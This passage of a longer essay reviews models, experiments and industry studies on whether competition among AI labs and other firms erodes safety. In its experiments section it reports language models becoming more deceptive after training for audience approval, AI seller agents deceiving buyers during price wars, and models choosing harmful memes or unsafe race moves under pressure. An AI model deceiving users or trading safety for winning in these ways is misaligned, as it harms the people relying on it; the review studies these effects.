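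If every lab has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the risk of disaster falls if the number of labs is below the critical number and rises if it is above. The likely reason is that a single lab has less influence over when AGI arrives if its rivals are richer. Below the critical number, a lab wants AGI sooner and spends on speed partly for that reason. When all the labs are richer, AGI will arrive soon anyway, so the extra money does more good if the lab spends it on safety. Above the critical number, a lab wants AGI later, which gives it a reason to go slowly. But when its rivals are richer, going slowly delays AGI very little, so the lab may as well try to win.

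Dziuda suggests that governments might therefore limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. This is some of the clearest formal support for concentration, though it concerns the number of labs at the frontier. In this model, a lab with most of the world's chatbot users, and very loyal ones, would still race if it had four rivals close behind it in research.

### Three labs and a common rule

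*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario with three labs to examine how much difference it would make if they all slowed down together. The scenario runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power goes to capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent and customers get the rest, but the labs' payoffs exclude customer revenue. A catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of all three. One lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win it.

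The racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 per cent. None of these numbers is an estimate. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The model's results, 69 months and 6 per cent, depend on these choices. If full speed instead carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the common rule reduces it to about 4 per cent.

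The gap between 18 and 69 months comes from what each lab requires in return for waiting. A month's delay gives safety research more time, which lowers the total hazard. Under the common rule the labs accept another month if it lowers the hazard by at least r, the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25 per cent. A racing lab accepts it only if the reduction is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term is three times r because each lab bears only a third of the hazard it adds. The second is the value of taking the prize from the other two. With κ at 7.5 per cent a month and π at one half, the total is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent, which is 33 times what the common rule requires.

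The number of labs also matters in Gan's model. Two racing labs take about 28 months, with a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe, while four or five take under 15 months, with an 81 per cent chance. Unlike in the previous model, each lab keeps all its computing power when another enters, so the extra speed comes entirely from the change in incentives.

Restraint by one lab lowers the chance of catastrophe much less than a rule for all three. If one lab alone cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs from 50 per cent of computing power to 35, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This is 27 per cent of the reduction the rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a single lab, provided it can commit convincingly, because they expect its competitors to slow down in response. In Gan's model, the response depends on the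 size of the prize, and if the prize is small enough, rivals speed up slightly when one lab slows down a little.

Requiring more safety work has a limited effect if each lab still chooses its own speed. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power, the labs put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. He therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, will not slow the race.

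Gan also finds that the race ends even without a rule if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so moving faster doesn't help any of them win the prize. Each lab's research also advances all the others, so the lab bears all the hazard it adds, and the labs slow to the pace the common rule would set. He grants that real publication would fall short of this, because labs publish late, keep some work private and have foreign rivals who read the results.

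Full sharing would probably have the opposite effect for a filter. A lab with a lead can restrict its models' newest abilities without losing users to an equally capable rival, and full sharing would remove that lead.

### When two labs hold back

Two rivals may restrain each other even without a rule. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances steadily on its own. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time, and the risk does not fall as that firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge.

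If the risk is low enough, both firms race, because the profit from being ahead outweighs it. If the risk is high enough, they advance only as fast as safety knowledge does, which the paper calls pacing. In between, either outcome is stable, because each firm does what it expects its rival to do. Faster progress in safety favours pacing. So does greater patience, because a patient firm cares more about the future profits a disaster would destroy.

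Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that pulls ahead in secret can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Filters are easier to check, since a competitor can ask a chatbot questions about viruses and see whether it refuses. Two labs that both feared the consequences of a chatbot-assisted attack could see each other's restraint almost at once. That would help only if the fear were strong enough, and for most kinds of misuse it probably isn't.

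Others doubt that a shared danger restrains labs. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when labs deploy. Every lab suffers it whoever deploys first, so it doesn't affect a lab's choice between deploying now and letting a rival deploy. Fudenberg and Koh get a different answer because a firm in their model can affect what its rival does. If the rival responds to a pause by pausing too, the danger falls.

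*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) compares a monopolist with two competitors in a related model, where each firm keeps developing until it stops for good. The monopolist stops once the percentage gain in profit from going further is no greater than the added risk of losing everything. For example, it would stop if another month of development raised later profits by 2 per cent but carried a 3 per cent chance of ending them. The two competitors never stop earlier than the monopolist, assuming that a rival's progress does not reduce the percentage gain from a firm's own progress.

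There is also a limit on how much further two competing firms go than a monopolist would. If each can see at once when the other stops, they stop no later than a firm would if it believed its rival was about to stop. In several of the worked examples, this is close to the monopolist's stopping point. If the firms can't see this quickly, or don't trust each other to be rational, both may keep going until a disaster happens.

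As in the earlier calculation of accident costs, the monopolist takes account only of its own losses.

### Releasing a model too early

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) brings customers back into the analysis. A firm has an AI product that may be unsafe, and it can release the product now or test it privately first. A monopolist chooses the release date that is best for society if the share of its harm that it does not have to pay for equals the ratio of its customers' net benefit to its profit.

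Suppose a safe product would earn a monopolist $10 billion and give its customers $20 billion of value beyond what they pay. The second ratio is two, so the monopolist's interests match society's if it is liable for a third of the harm. If it is liable for only a hundredth, it is too eager to release. If it raises its prices and keeps $25 billion of the same $30 billion, it must be liable for five sixths of the harm for its interests to match society's. A firm that keeps more of its product's value as profit therefore needs more liability to keep it careful, which counts against the idea that market power by itself makes a firm cautious.

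With two firms, the first to release gets a larger share of the market. Both may release immediately even though both would earn more by testing first. This is more likely when their technologies are similar, because if one firm's product is safe, its rival's probably is too. A firm that waits and finds its product safe will therefore probably be left with the smaller share. But similar technologies also let one firm learn from the other's mistakes, so each may delay in the hope that the other will release first. Choi and colleagues count this delay as a failure when the firms would jointly earn more by releasing, though people outside the market might welcome it.

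### Models in which competition helps

The competing firms in Tsoy's model are the lab's customers, such as travel agencies that all use its chatbot to talk to travellers. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency that used it suffers the damage to its reputation.

Suppose five agencies offer services that are halfway between unrelated and identical. By Tsoy's formulas, a small reduction in accident costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to an agency that achieves it alone as to each agency if all five achieve it together. The agencies therefore invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profit.

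Adding agencies does not always make the chatbot safer. More competition also lowers each agency's profit, which makes a safer model worth less to it, so total investment in safety can fall. The lab itself may still invest too little, because it has to bargain with each agency over fees. The main model has only one lab, so it cannot show whether a dominant lab invests more than one with rivals.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) considers a doctor who consults AI models from several competing providers, each with its own interests. One provider wants her to prescribe its sponsor's drug and another wants her to prescribe a competing drug, but all of them would otherwise like the patient to get well. No single model is trustworthy, but if the biases cancel out on average, the doctor can do as well as she would with a model that fully shared her goals.

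The result requires some weighted average of the providers' interests to be close to the user's own. If she were getting poor advice, a switch to honest advice would raise that average, so at least one provider would gain by switching. In equilibrium no provider can gain by changing its conduct, so the advice she gets must already be nearly as good as honest advice. If the average differs from her interests by at most ε, she loses at most 2ε. In one version of the model, she compares the providers and picks the best, and the guarantee then holds without any further assumption about what a single honest provider could teach her.

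Collina and colleagues tested the condition by giving a language model 100 differently worded instructions and comparing the judgements of each resulting version with a target. The best weighted mix of versions had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single version on ethical questions, and over 70 per cent less on film ratings. So a mix can be much closer to a person's values than any single version in it. But the condition fails if all providers lean the same way. For example, if every company wants users to spend more time chatting, averaging the companies' interests won't remove that bias.

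The guarantee also covers only the user's own interests. When the vaccine student asks a harmless question about a viral protein, this kind of competition should get her an answer, because some provider will gain by giving one. The guarantee does not protect the people a virus might infect. A user who wants to make a weapon benefits in the same way as the student if some providers care little enough about the victims. If every provider strongly objects to weapons, no average of their interests matches his, and the guarantee does not apply to him.

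### Who bears the harm

The two groups of models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about who gets hurt. Suppose a safety measure prevents $10 of harm per user each month but annoys each user as much as a $2 price rise would. If all of the harm would have fallen on the users, the measure leaves each of them $8 better off. If they know this, a lab without the measure will lose customers to a lab that has it, so competition encourages safety. If only 1 per cent of the harm would have fallen on the users, each of them gets 10 cents of protection for $2 of annoyance, and the lab that adopts the measure will lose customers instead. Users are better off with the measure only if more than a fifth of the harm would have fallen on them.

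Harms from AI range from those that fall mostly on the customer, such as bad medical advice, to those that fall mostly on other people, such as an engineered virus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives non-consensual intimate imagery as an example of harm to third parties, because the customer makes an image of someone else. A law can make the customer bear more of the cost of harm to others. In Tsoy's model, larger fines for accidents do this to businesses that use the AI, which leads to more investment in safety.

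In the race models, a disaster harms everyone, including the labs. Labs spend on safety only to protect themselves, and rivals weaken that motive by giving each lab more to gain from speed. Having fewer labs therefore helps most when a disaster is big enough to ruin the lab that causes it, as an engineered pandemic might be. A wave of fraud against a few thousand pensioners who have never used a chatbot would do very little harm to a dominant lab, and a lab in these models would not put up with complaints from its users to prevent it.

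## Experiments on competition and conduct

The race models assume that competitors work out their best move. Experimenters have put people, and more recently AI models, into small artificial markets and races to see what they do. In these experiments, competition makes conduct slightly worse on average, but the effect is smaller and less consistent than the most famous result suggests.

### Trading away a mouse

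In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Falk and Szech offered people in Bonn a choice between €10 and the life of a mouse. The mice were left over from animal experiments and would otherwise have died, and participants first watched a video of mice being gassed. Of 124 people who decided alone, 46 per cent took the money. In a second version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of the 36 sellers, 72 per cent were willing to accept €10 or less. In a larger market with many traders, sellers asked for only about €5, according to Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013), and trading had no such effect when the item was credit at a local shop.

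Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, called the conclusion that markets erode morals unfounded. The clearest problem is that people deciding alone chose once, while traders bargained for ten rounds and Falk and Szech counted the lowest price each seller would accept in any round. A seller who refused for nine rounds and agreed in one therefore counted as willing to sell.

In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) separated the two explanations in an experiment with 604 students in Zurich. The students could take up to 20 francs for themselves or let the experimenters give a charity 60 francs, enough to pay for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. The table shows the share of students who would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

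| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41% | 69% |
| Two people bargain | 42% | 75% |

The difference between the top-left and bottom-right cells matches Falk and Szech's gap almost exactly, but nearly all of it comes from the extra rounds. The remaining difference, between 69 and 75 per cent, could easily be chance, and it disappears if the comparison uses each person's typical choice over the ten rounds instead of their lowest. If this carries over to companies, a lab that reconsiders an unpopular filter every month has many chances to drop it, however large its market share.

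Even without this flaw, the comparison would be between a market and no market, so we could not learn from it whether a seller with one rival behaves better than a seller with ten.

### When sellers can avoid the harm

The mouse traders could not trade without killing the mouse. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) gave sellers a harmless alternative that cost more to make, which is closer to a lab's choice about a filter. The Swiss part of the study, described in an earlier version by Bartling and Weber (2013), had 517 participants.

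Each market had six sellers, five buyers and five outsiders. Everyone started each round with 100 points, which were later exchanged for cash. A harmful and a harmless product were each worth 50 points to a buyer. The harmful one cost nothing to make but took 60 points from an outsider, while the harmless one cost 10 points to make. Each seller could sell one unit, so at least one seller always sold nothing.

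The harmless product made up 44 per cent of sales, and its share stayed fairly steady over 24 rounds. If everyone had cared only about their own money, only the harmful product would have sold. By the end, buyers were paying about 5 points more for the harmless one, so they and the sellers split its extra cost roughly equally.

Bartling and Weber then increased competition by raising the number of sellers from six to eight. Prices fell, and the harmless product's share rose to 54 per cent, though the rise could be due to chance. They suggest that buyers who paid less had more left to spend on sparing the outsider, which resembles Shleifer's point about richer societies. This is the most direct test here of whether more sellers means worse conduct, and it found no sign of that. But the original market, with six sellers competing for five buyers, was already competitive, so the result doesn't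 show what a dominant seller would do.

Buyers' behaviour also matters for AI, because some users may accept a filter out of concern for the people it protects, which would reduce the number who leave any lab that imposes one. A replication recorded by FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* again found many people willing to pay to avoid harm, and it made little difference whether the harm fell on one person or was spread over many. But buyers in the Swiss markets knew that giving up 5 points would save a stranger 60, whereas a chatbot user cannot see what a virus filter prevents, and the filter may prevent nothing for years. When buyers had to pay one point to learn which products were harmful, they did so only 42 per cent of the time.

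### Forty-five versions of one question

These experiments reach different conclusions partly because their designs differ. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tested how much the design matters by asking research teams to create their own online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They ran 45 of the designs and randomly assigned each of 18,123 participants to the competitive or non-competitive version of one design.

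In one design, people earned 10p for each puzzle they reported solving, which gave them a reason to lie. The competitive version paid them another 70p if they reported more than a randomly chosen participant. In another design, people did a dull task with on-screen sliders, and the competitive version offered £10 to the best of 25. Everyone then decided how much of a separate 50p to give to charity.

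Across all the designs combined, competition made conduct worse by 0.086 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144), which is a very small effect. If conduct follows a bell curve, a random person from the competitive group would behave worse than a random person from the other group about 52 times in 100.

Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of 0.17, which is larger than the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve conduct in about three designs out of ten. Any single experiment, including the famous mouse experiment, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

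Whether participants won or lost may explain part of the variation. One of the 45 teams reports in The Conversation (2023) that people who lost a number-guessing contest became 0.34 standard deviations more dishonest afterwards, while winners did not change. The team found this by exploring its data, and nobody had yet replicated it. If the finding is right, a lab's position relative to its rivals may matter more than how many rivals it has.

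### Racing against one rival

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people recruited online play two companies in a technology race. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and immediately earned the player more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

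Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also plays Safe every round ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize but faces a 10 per cent chance of a setback, even at the highest maximum risk. That player's expected score is about 99 points. So the game strongly rewards being slightly ahead, as the theoretical race models do.

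In the planned tests, players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Later analysis of 338 players found that they responded mainly to each other's choices. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

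The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step further ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant and depended on which other variables were in the analysis. The experimenters also did not assign anyone to fall behind. Every player had exactly one rival, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment cannot show whether competition makes people more willing to endanger strangers.

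Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested seven language models in the same race. People had chosen Unsafe in 56 per cent of the first five rounds. The models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, although the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

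It is also unclear how well such models understand the game. A smaller model that Pham and colleagues tested for comprehension recalled the rules 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. Telling a model how much its company's executive liked risk changed its rate of Unsafe choices by at least 50 percentage points from one extreme to the other. We can learn from these results how particular models respond to particular prompts, but very little about how the companies that make them would behave.

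### Training models to win customers

Competition might also affect safety by changing how companies train their models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, one Qwen and one Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and another language model played 20 people who each said which version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version and, in one method, also on the audience's reasons. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

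The table shows results for the method that used the audience's reasons. "Gain" is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50 per cent. The other columns give the share of messages that a third language model judged misleading or false.

| Task | Model | Gain | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
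| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception usually increased. El and Zou report the largest change as a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation, or about three more false posts per hundred. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

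El and Zou attribute the change to market competition, but their experiment did not vary the amount of competition. They compared models before and after training to please an audience, and a monopolist could train its model the same way to increase sales. The results show that training for approval can make a model less honest, but not that a lab with fewer rivals would train for approval any less.

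*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* comes closer to isolating competition. This 2026 simulation put AI sellers under pressure from higher platform fees, debt or a price war. In markets that combined seller ratings with a safeguard called a warrant, sellers almost never deceived buyers when the pressure came from fees or debt. During a price war, they deceived buyers about as much as sellers did in markets with ratings alone. So a safeguard that limits deception under other financial pressure may fail when rivals cut prices.

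Fear of going out of business may also matter, since a small lab can be much closer to failure than a dominant one. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten language models choose internet memes to post for upvotes. Some of the memes were harmful, such as those with slurs or invented claims about a public figure. All ten models chose harmful memes more often when they had to reach a target to stay in the game, by about 15 percentage points on average. Yet when the models competed in tournaments, the more ethical ones tended to finish higher. Three of the models also chose harmful memes more often when advising a client than when playing for themselves, so the pressure to survive cannot be the whole explanation.

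### The missing experiment

These experiments can suggest which way competition pushes people who have a few minutes to decide and a few pounds at stake. A lab's decision also involves a board, lawyers and employees who may resign, and its customers may stay for years and remember how it treated them. More importantly for the argument about dominance, none of the experiments varies a firm's market share and then has the firm impose a rule on its users.

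An experiment could pay some participants to act as owners of competing services and others to act as users. The experimenters would give some owners a large share of the users by making it expensive to switch, and give others close rivals. Each owner could then turn on a filter that costs every user a little money and protects a donation to charity. The share of owners who turned it on would measure willingness. To measure ability, the experimenters would turn on the filter themselves in a second version, and count how many users left and how much profit the owner lost. They could also let users go to a rival for whatever the filter blocked, and measure how much of the donation remained.

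## Statistical studies of safety and competition in other industries

Nobody has run that experiment with real companies either. But competition sometimes changes for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as when a government lets patients choose their hospital, and economists can then measure how safety changed. They can also compare places where firms have many rivals with places where they have few. The results are mixed. Garages with more rivals let more polluting cars pass emissions tests, while English hospitals with more rivals became better at keeping heart attack patients alive.

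The difference may come from who bears the harm, as it did in the models of competing labs. A driver wants her car to pass its exhaust test even if it pollutes, because other people breathe the fumes, whereas a patient wants good care because her own life is at risk. This explanation fits the garages well, but it fits the hospitals less well than the headline result suggests.

### Customers who want leniency

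New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test and licenses private garages to carry it out. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzes 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. It counts each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and compares pass rates for cars of the same model with similar age and mileage.

Each extra rival raised the chance of a pass by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 93 per cent of cars pass anyway, this means that for each extra rival, garages passed roughly one in eighty of the cars that would otherwise have failed. Bennett and colleagues estimate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests if no garage had had a rival so close. The first rival probably had about three times the effect of the average one.

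Two comparisons suggest that the garages were cheating to keep customers. The test reads a car's onboard computer, and a mechanic can erase the stored faults just before the test. Erasing them also resets some of the computer's self-checks. Cars built before 2001 could pass with two self-checks unfinished, but newer cars were allowed only one, so cheating was harder with newer cars. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby.

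Competition also had no clear effect on the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to change garage. This matches the theoretical point about captive and marginal users, because garages did favours for the customers they were most likely to lose. New garages responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones did. Nearly three quarters of new garages stopped testing within two years, so they needed customers most urgently.

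The study's main weakness is that garages choose where to open, and Bennett and colleagues accept that they cannot definitively show cause and effect. The state also fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a strict garage cannot make up for its strictness by charging less. Dewatripont and Tirole expected competition to worsen conduct when prices are fixed like this, so the result applies better to free chatbots than to paid ones.

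Garages without a close rival were only slightly more likely to be strict. Of these garages, 10.9 per cent were among the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9.1 per cent of the others. They were not true monopolies, since some of their customers could no doubt drive a little further. But the small difference suggests that having no close rival allows garages to be strict more than it causes them to be.

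The garages were also breaking a law that applied to all of them. State officials carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 and revoked 66 licences, but leniency still varied with the number of rivals. A common rule removes the competitive disadvantage of being strict only if firms expect their rivals to obey it.

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. A company that wants to borrow pays an agency to grade how likely the company is to repay. The company wants a high grade because it lowers the interest rate. Investors use the grade for free and want it to be accurate. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), dominated the business until a third, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

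Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries where Fitch grew quickly with industries where it grew slowly, using ratings from 1995 to 2006. When Fitch's market share was 14 percentage points higher, S&P's company ratings were higher by an average of one-fifth of a step, where a step is, for example, from A− to A. When they compared each company with itself over time, the effect was closer to one-ninth of a step, and the evidence was weaker.

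The grades also became less informative. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was small, companies with a low ("speculative") grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a high one, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was large. Companies' accounts still predicted default equally well, so it had probably not become harder to judge who would repay.

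Becker and Milbourn suggest that a rating agency protects its reputation because accuracy brings it future business, and that a new rival makes that future business less valuable. They cite a June 2007 analyst's note that says S&P claimed "reputation is more important than revenues". On their account, this is more likely to be true of an agency with few rivals.

However, Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose grades were rising for some other reason. Becker and Milbourn tried to deal with this by predicting Fitch's later share of each industry from its share in 1995. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's share and grades after controlling for unobserved differences between industries.

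Research on other kinds of debt is inconclusive. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* covers complex securities in a period when the established agencies had a very poor reputation. It found that new agencies gave higher grades than the established ones, and it found suggestive evidence that the established ones raised their grades in response. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P and Moody's gave governments higher grades after Fitch gained market share, but lower grades after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. The ratings evidence is therefore much weaker than the evidence from garages.

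### Customers who want protection

Until 2006, the National Health Service (NHS) in England sent most patients to a hospital that had a contract with their local health authority. From that year, family doctors had to offer patients a choice of hospitals for planned treatment. At about the same time, the government fixed the price of almost every treatment, so hospitals could attract patients only by offering better or quicker care.

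Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2011), in *Death by Market Power*, compared hospitals in 2003 and 2007, before and after a reform that let patients choose their hospital. The reform could change little for a hospital with no others nearby, so they tested whether hospitals with more potential rivals improved faster. They measured concentration by adding up the squares of the hospitals' market shares, which gives 0.5 for two equal hospitals and 0.25 for four. Where concentration was 10 per cent lower, the heart attack death rate was about 2.5 per cent lower after the reform. At the average death rate of 13.2 per cent, that is about one fewer death per 300 heart attack patients. Hospitals with more competition did not spend more to achieve this.

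The published version of the paper appeared in 2013. The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) summarizes it and puts the difference in heart attack survival between the hospitals facing the most competition and those facing the least at 2.3 percentage points.

Gaynor and colleagues used heart attack patients for this test because they arrive by ambulance and don't compare hospitals first. When patients can choose, sicker people may go to better hospitals and make those hospitals look worse. But the result then depends on competition for planned operations improving the whole hospital, including its emergency care. Without controls for patients, staff and local health, the main estimate also falls by more than half and could be due to chance, although the estimates for deaths from all causes and for heart attack deaths including those outside hospital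 remain significant. A commentator for the Health Foundation, a British charity, thought that competition might have a marginal benefit at best, and not enough to justify a title like "Death by market power".

Later studies used individual patient records over a longer period. *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality* (Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues, 2018) covers three emergency conditions from 2002 to 2010. *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2020) covers three planned operations, for which patients could actually choose their hospital. The table gives the estimated effect of the reform on a hospital with an average amount of competition.

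| Condition or operation | Could patients choose? | Outcome | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | No | Death within 30 days | No clear effect |
| Stroke | No | Death within 30 days | No clear effect |
| Hip fracture | No | Death within 30 days | 0.62 lower |
| Hip replacement | Yes | Emergency readmission | 0.57 higher |
| Knee replacement | Yes | Emergency readmission | 0.30 higher |
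| Coronary bypass | Yes | Readmission or death | No clear effect |

Quality fell for two of the three operations that hospitals were competing for. Before the reform, 5.7 per cent of hip replacement patients had to return to hospital as emergencies, so an increase of 0.57 percentage points is a rise of about a tenth. The simple grouping predicts the opposite, because patients care whether their hip is fitted well.

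Moscelli and colleagues think the likely reason is financial. By their rough calculations, the fixed price did not cover the cost of a hip or knee replacement, and hospitals lost more on these than on heart bypasses. When patients become more sensitive to quality, a hospital that loses money on each extra patient has a reason to lower quality slightly so that fewer come. The researchers also suspect that staff shifted effort to hip fractures, which the same departments treat and for which death rates fell.

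Competition can also reduce quality when patients cannot observe it. Under an earlier system of competition in the NHS, in the 1990s, health authorities bargained with hospitals over price. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003), in *Competition and Quality*, followed heart attack death rates from 1991 to 1999, while governments first promoted competition and later discouraged it. They measured competition by the number of hospitals within half an hour's drive. In the later journal version, Propper and colleagues report that competition was associated with higher death rates but shorter waits. The health authorities could see prices and waiting times but had little information about death rates.

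So competition encourages firms to offer whatever profitable customers can see and want. It favors a measure that protects customers only if they notice it and the firm gains by attracting them. Leniency at the garages meets both conditions. A driver sees at once whether her car has passed, and if she comes back, she brings repair work worth far more than the test. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year, and garages typically kept about half of such bills after direct costs.

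### Firms with something to lose

Whatever its customers want, a firm can also be cautious because an accident would cost it its future profits. Economists have studied this most in banking. A banking licence, or charter, used to be valuable because governments limited how many banks could compete in an area. A bank's charter value is the value of the profits it can expect from staying in business.

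Suppose a bank with a charter value of $100 million is considering a risky set of loans, which are equally likely to earn it $60 million or ruin it. If the bank is ruined, the owners lose only the charter, and deposit insurance repays the savers, so the savers don't object to the risk. The loans have an expected value to the owners of 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100, or a loss of $20 million, so the owners refuse them. If new competitors reduce the charter value to $40 million, the same loans have an expected gain of $10 million, and the owners accept them.

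Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why American deposit insurance worked well for most of fifty years and then ran into trouble in the early 1980s. He tested it on 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986, when states were removing limits on competition. He measured charter value as the ratio of a bank's market value to the book value of its assets. Banks with a higher ratio held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer.

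But a high ratio may also be a sign of good management, which may itself make banks safer. Later studies of the link between charter value and risk have had mixed results. Boyd and De Nicoló argued in 2005 that the theory leaves out the borrowers. A bank with market power charges higher interest on its loans, which makes its borrowers more likely to take risks and default. Market power could therefore make a bank's loans riskier even if it makes the bank's own decisions more careful.

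Airline accidents are a more direct measure of safety. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits tended to be followed by more accidents, especially at the smaller airlines. A struggling airline might cut spending on maintenance or training because this saves money immediately, while the resulting danger may not become apparent for years.

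Rose compared more and less profitable airlines, not markets with more and fewer competitors. A badly run airline may be both unprofitable and unsafe, and accidents are so rare that a few crashes can affect the results. Peter Madsen's *Perils and Profits* (2013) found that safety depended on how close an airline was to its profit target. American airlines as a whole also became safer after 1978, when the government stopped controlling their fares and routes and competition increased. Better aircraft and strict federal safety rules probably explain much of the improvement, so it doesn't refute Rose. But it shows that a large increase in competition need not make an industry more dangerous when a regulator enforces a common standard.

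### What protected profits pay for

None of these studies tests whether owners with money to spare spend it on things they personally care about. Sandra Black and Philip Strahan came closer in *The Division of Spoils* (2001), again using American banks. From the 1970s, states gradually let banks open more branches and let in banks from other states. States did this in different years, so Black and Strahan could compare bank employees' wages in states that had already opened their markets with wages in those that had not.

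After a state opened its banking market, men's wages in the industry fell by about 12 per cent and women's by about 3 per cent. Women also came to hold a larger share of managerial jobs. Protected banks seem to have shared their extra profits with employees, mostly men, until competition meant they could no longer afford to. This fits Becker's theory that competition makes it harder for employers to afford to discriminate.

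The finding doesn't prove that the owners were prejudiced. Men may have had more to lose because they held the jobs with the most bargaining power, or banks may have reorganised in ways that happened to favour women. But whether or not the owners were prejudiced, the protected banks spent money in a way that competition later discouraged.

If Black and Strahan are right, their study is some of the better evidence that market power lets a firm act on its preferences. In their account, the preference was discrimination, and banks protected from competition paid men higher wages. The banks could have spent that money on a crèche or free banking for the poor, since protection from competition doesn't determine which preferences a firm acts on.

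Much of the banks' extra profit in the study went to employees, who presumably had some power to claim it. If an AI lab's researchers are hard to replace and many of them worry about safety, spare profit might pay for the safety measures they want, but it might equally go into their salaries.

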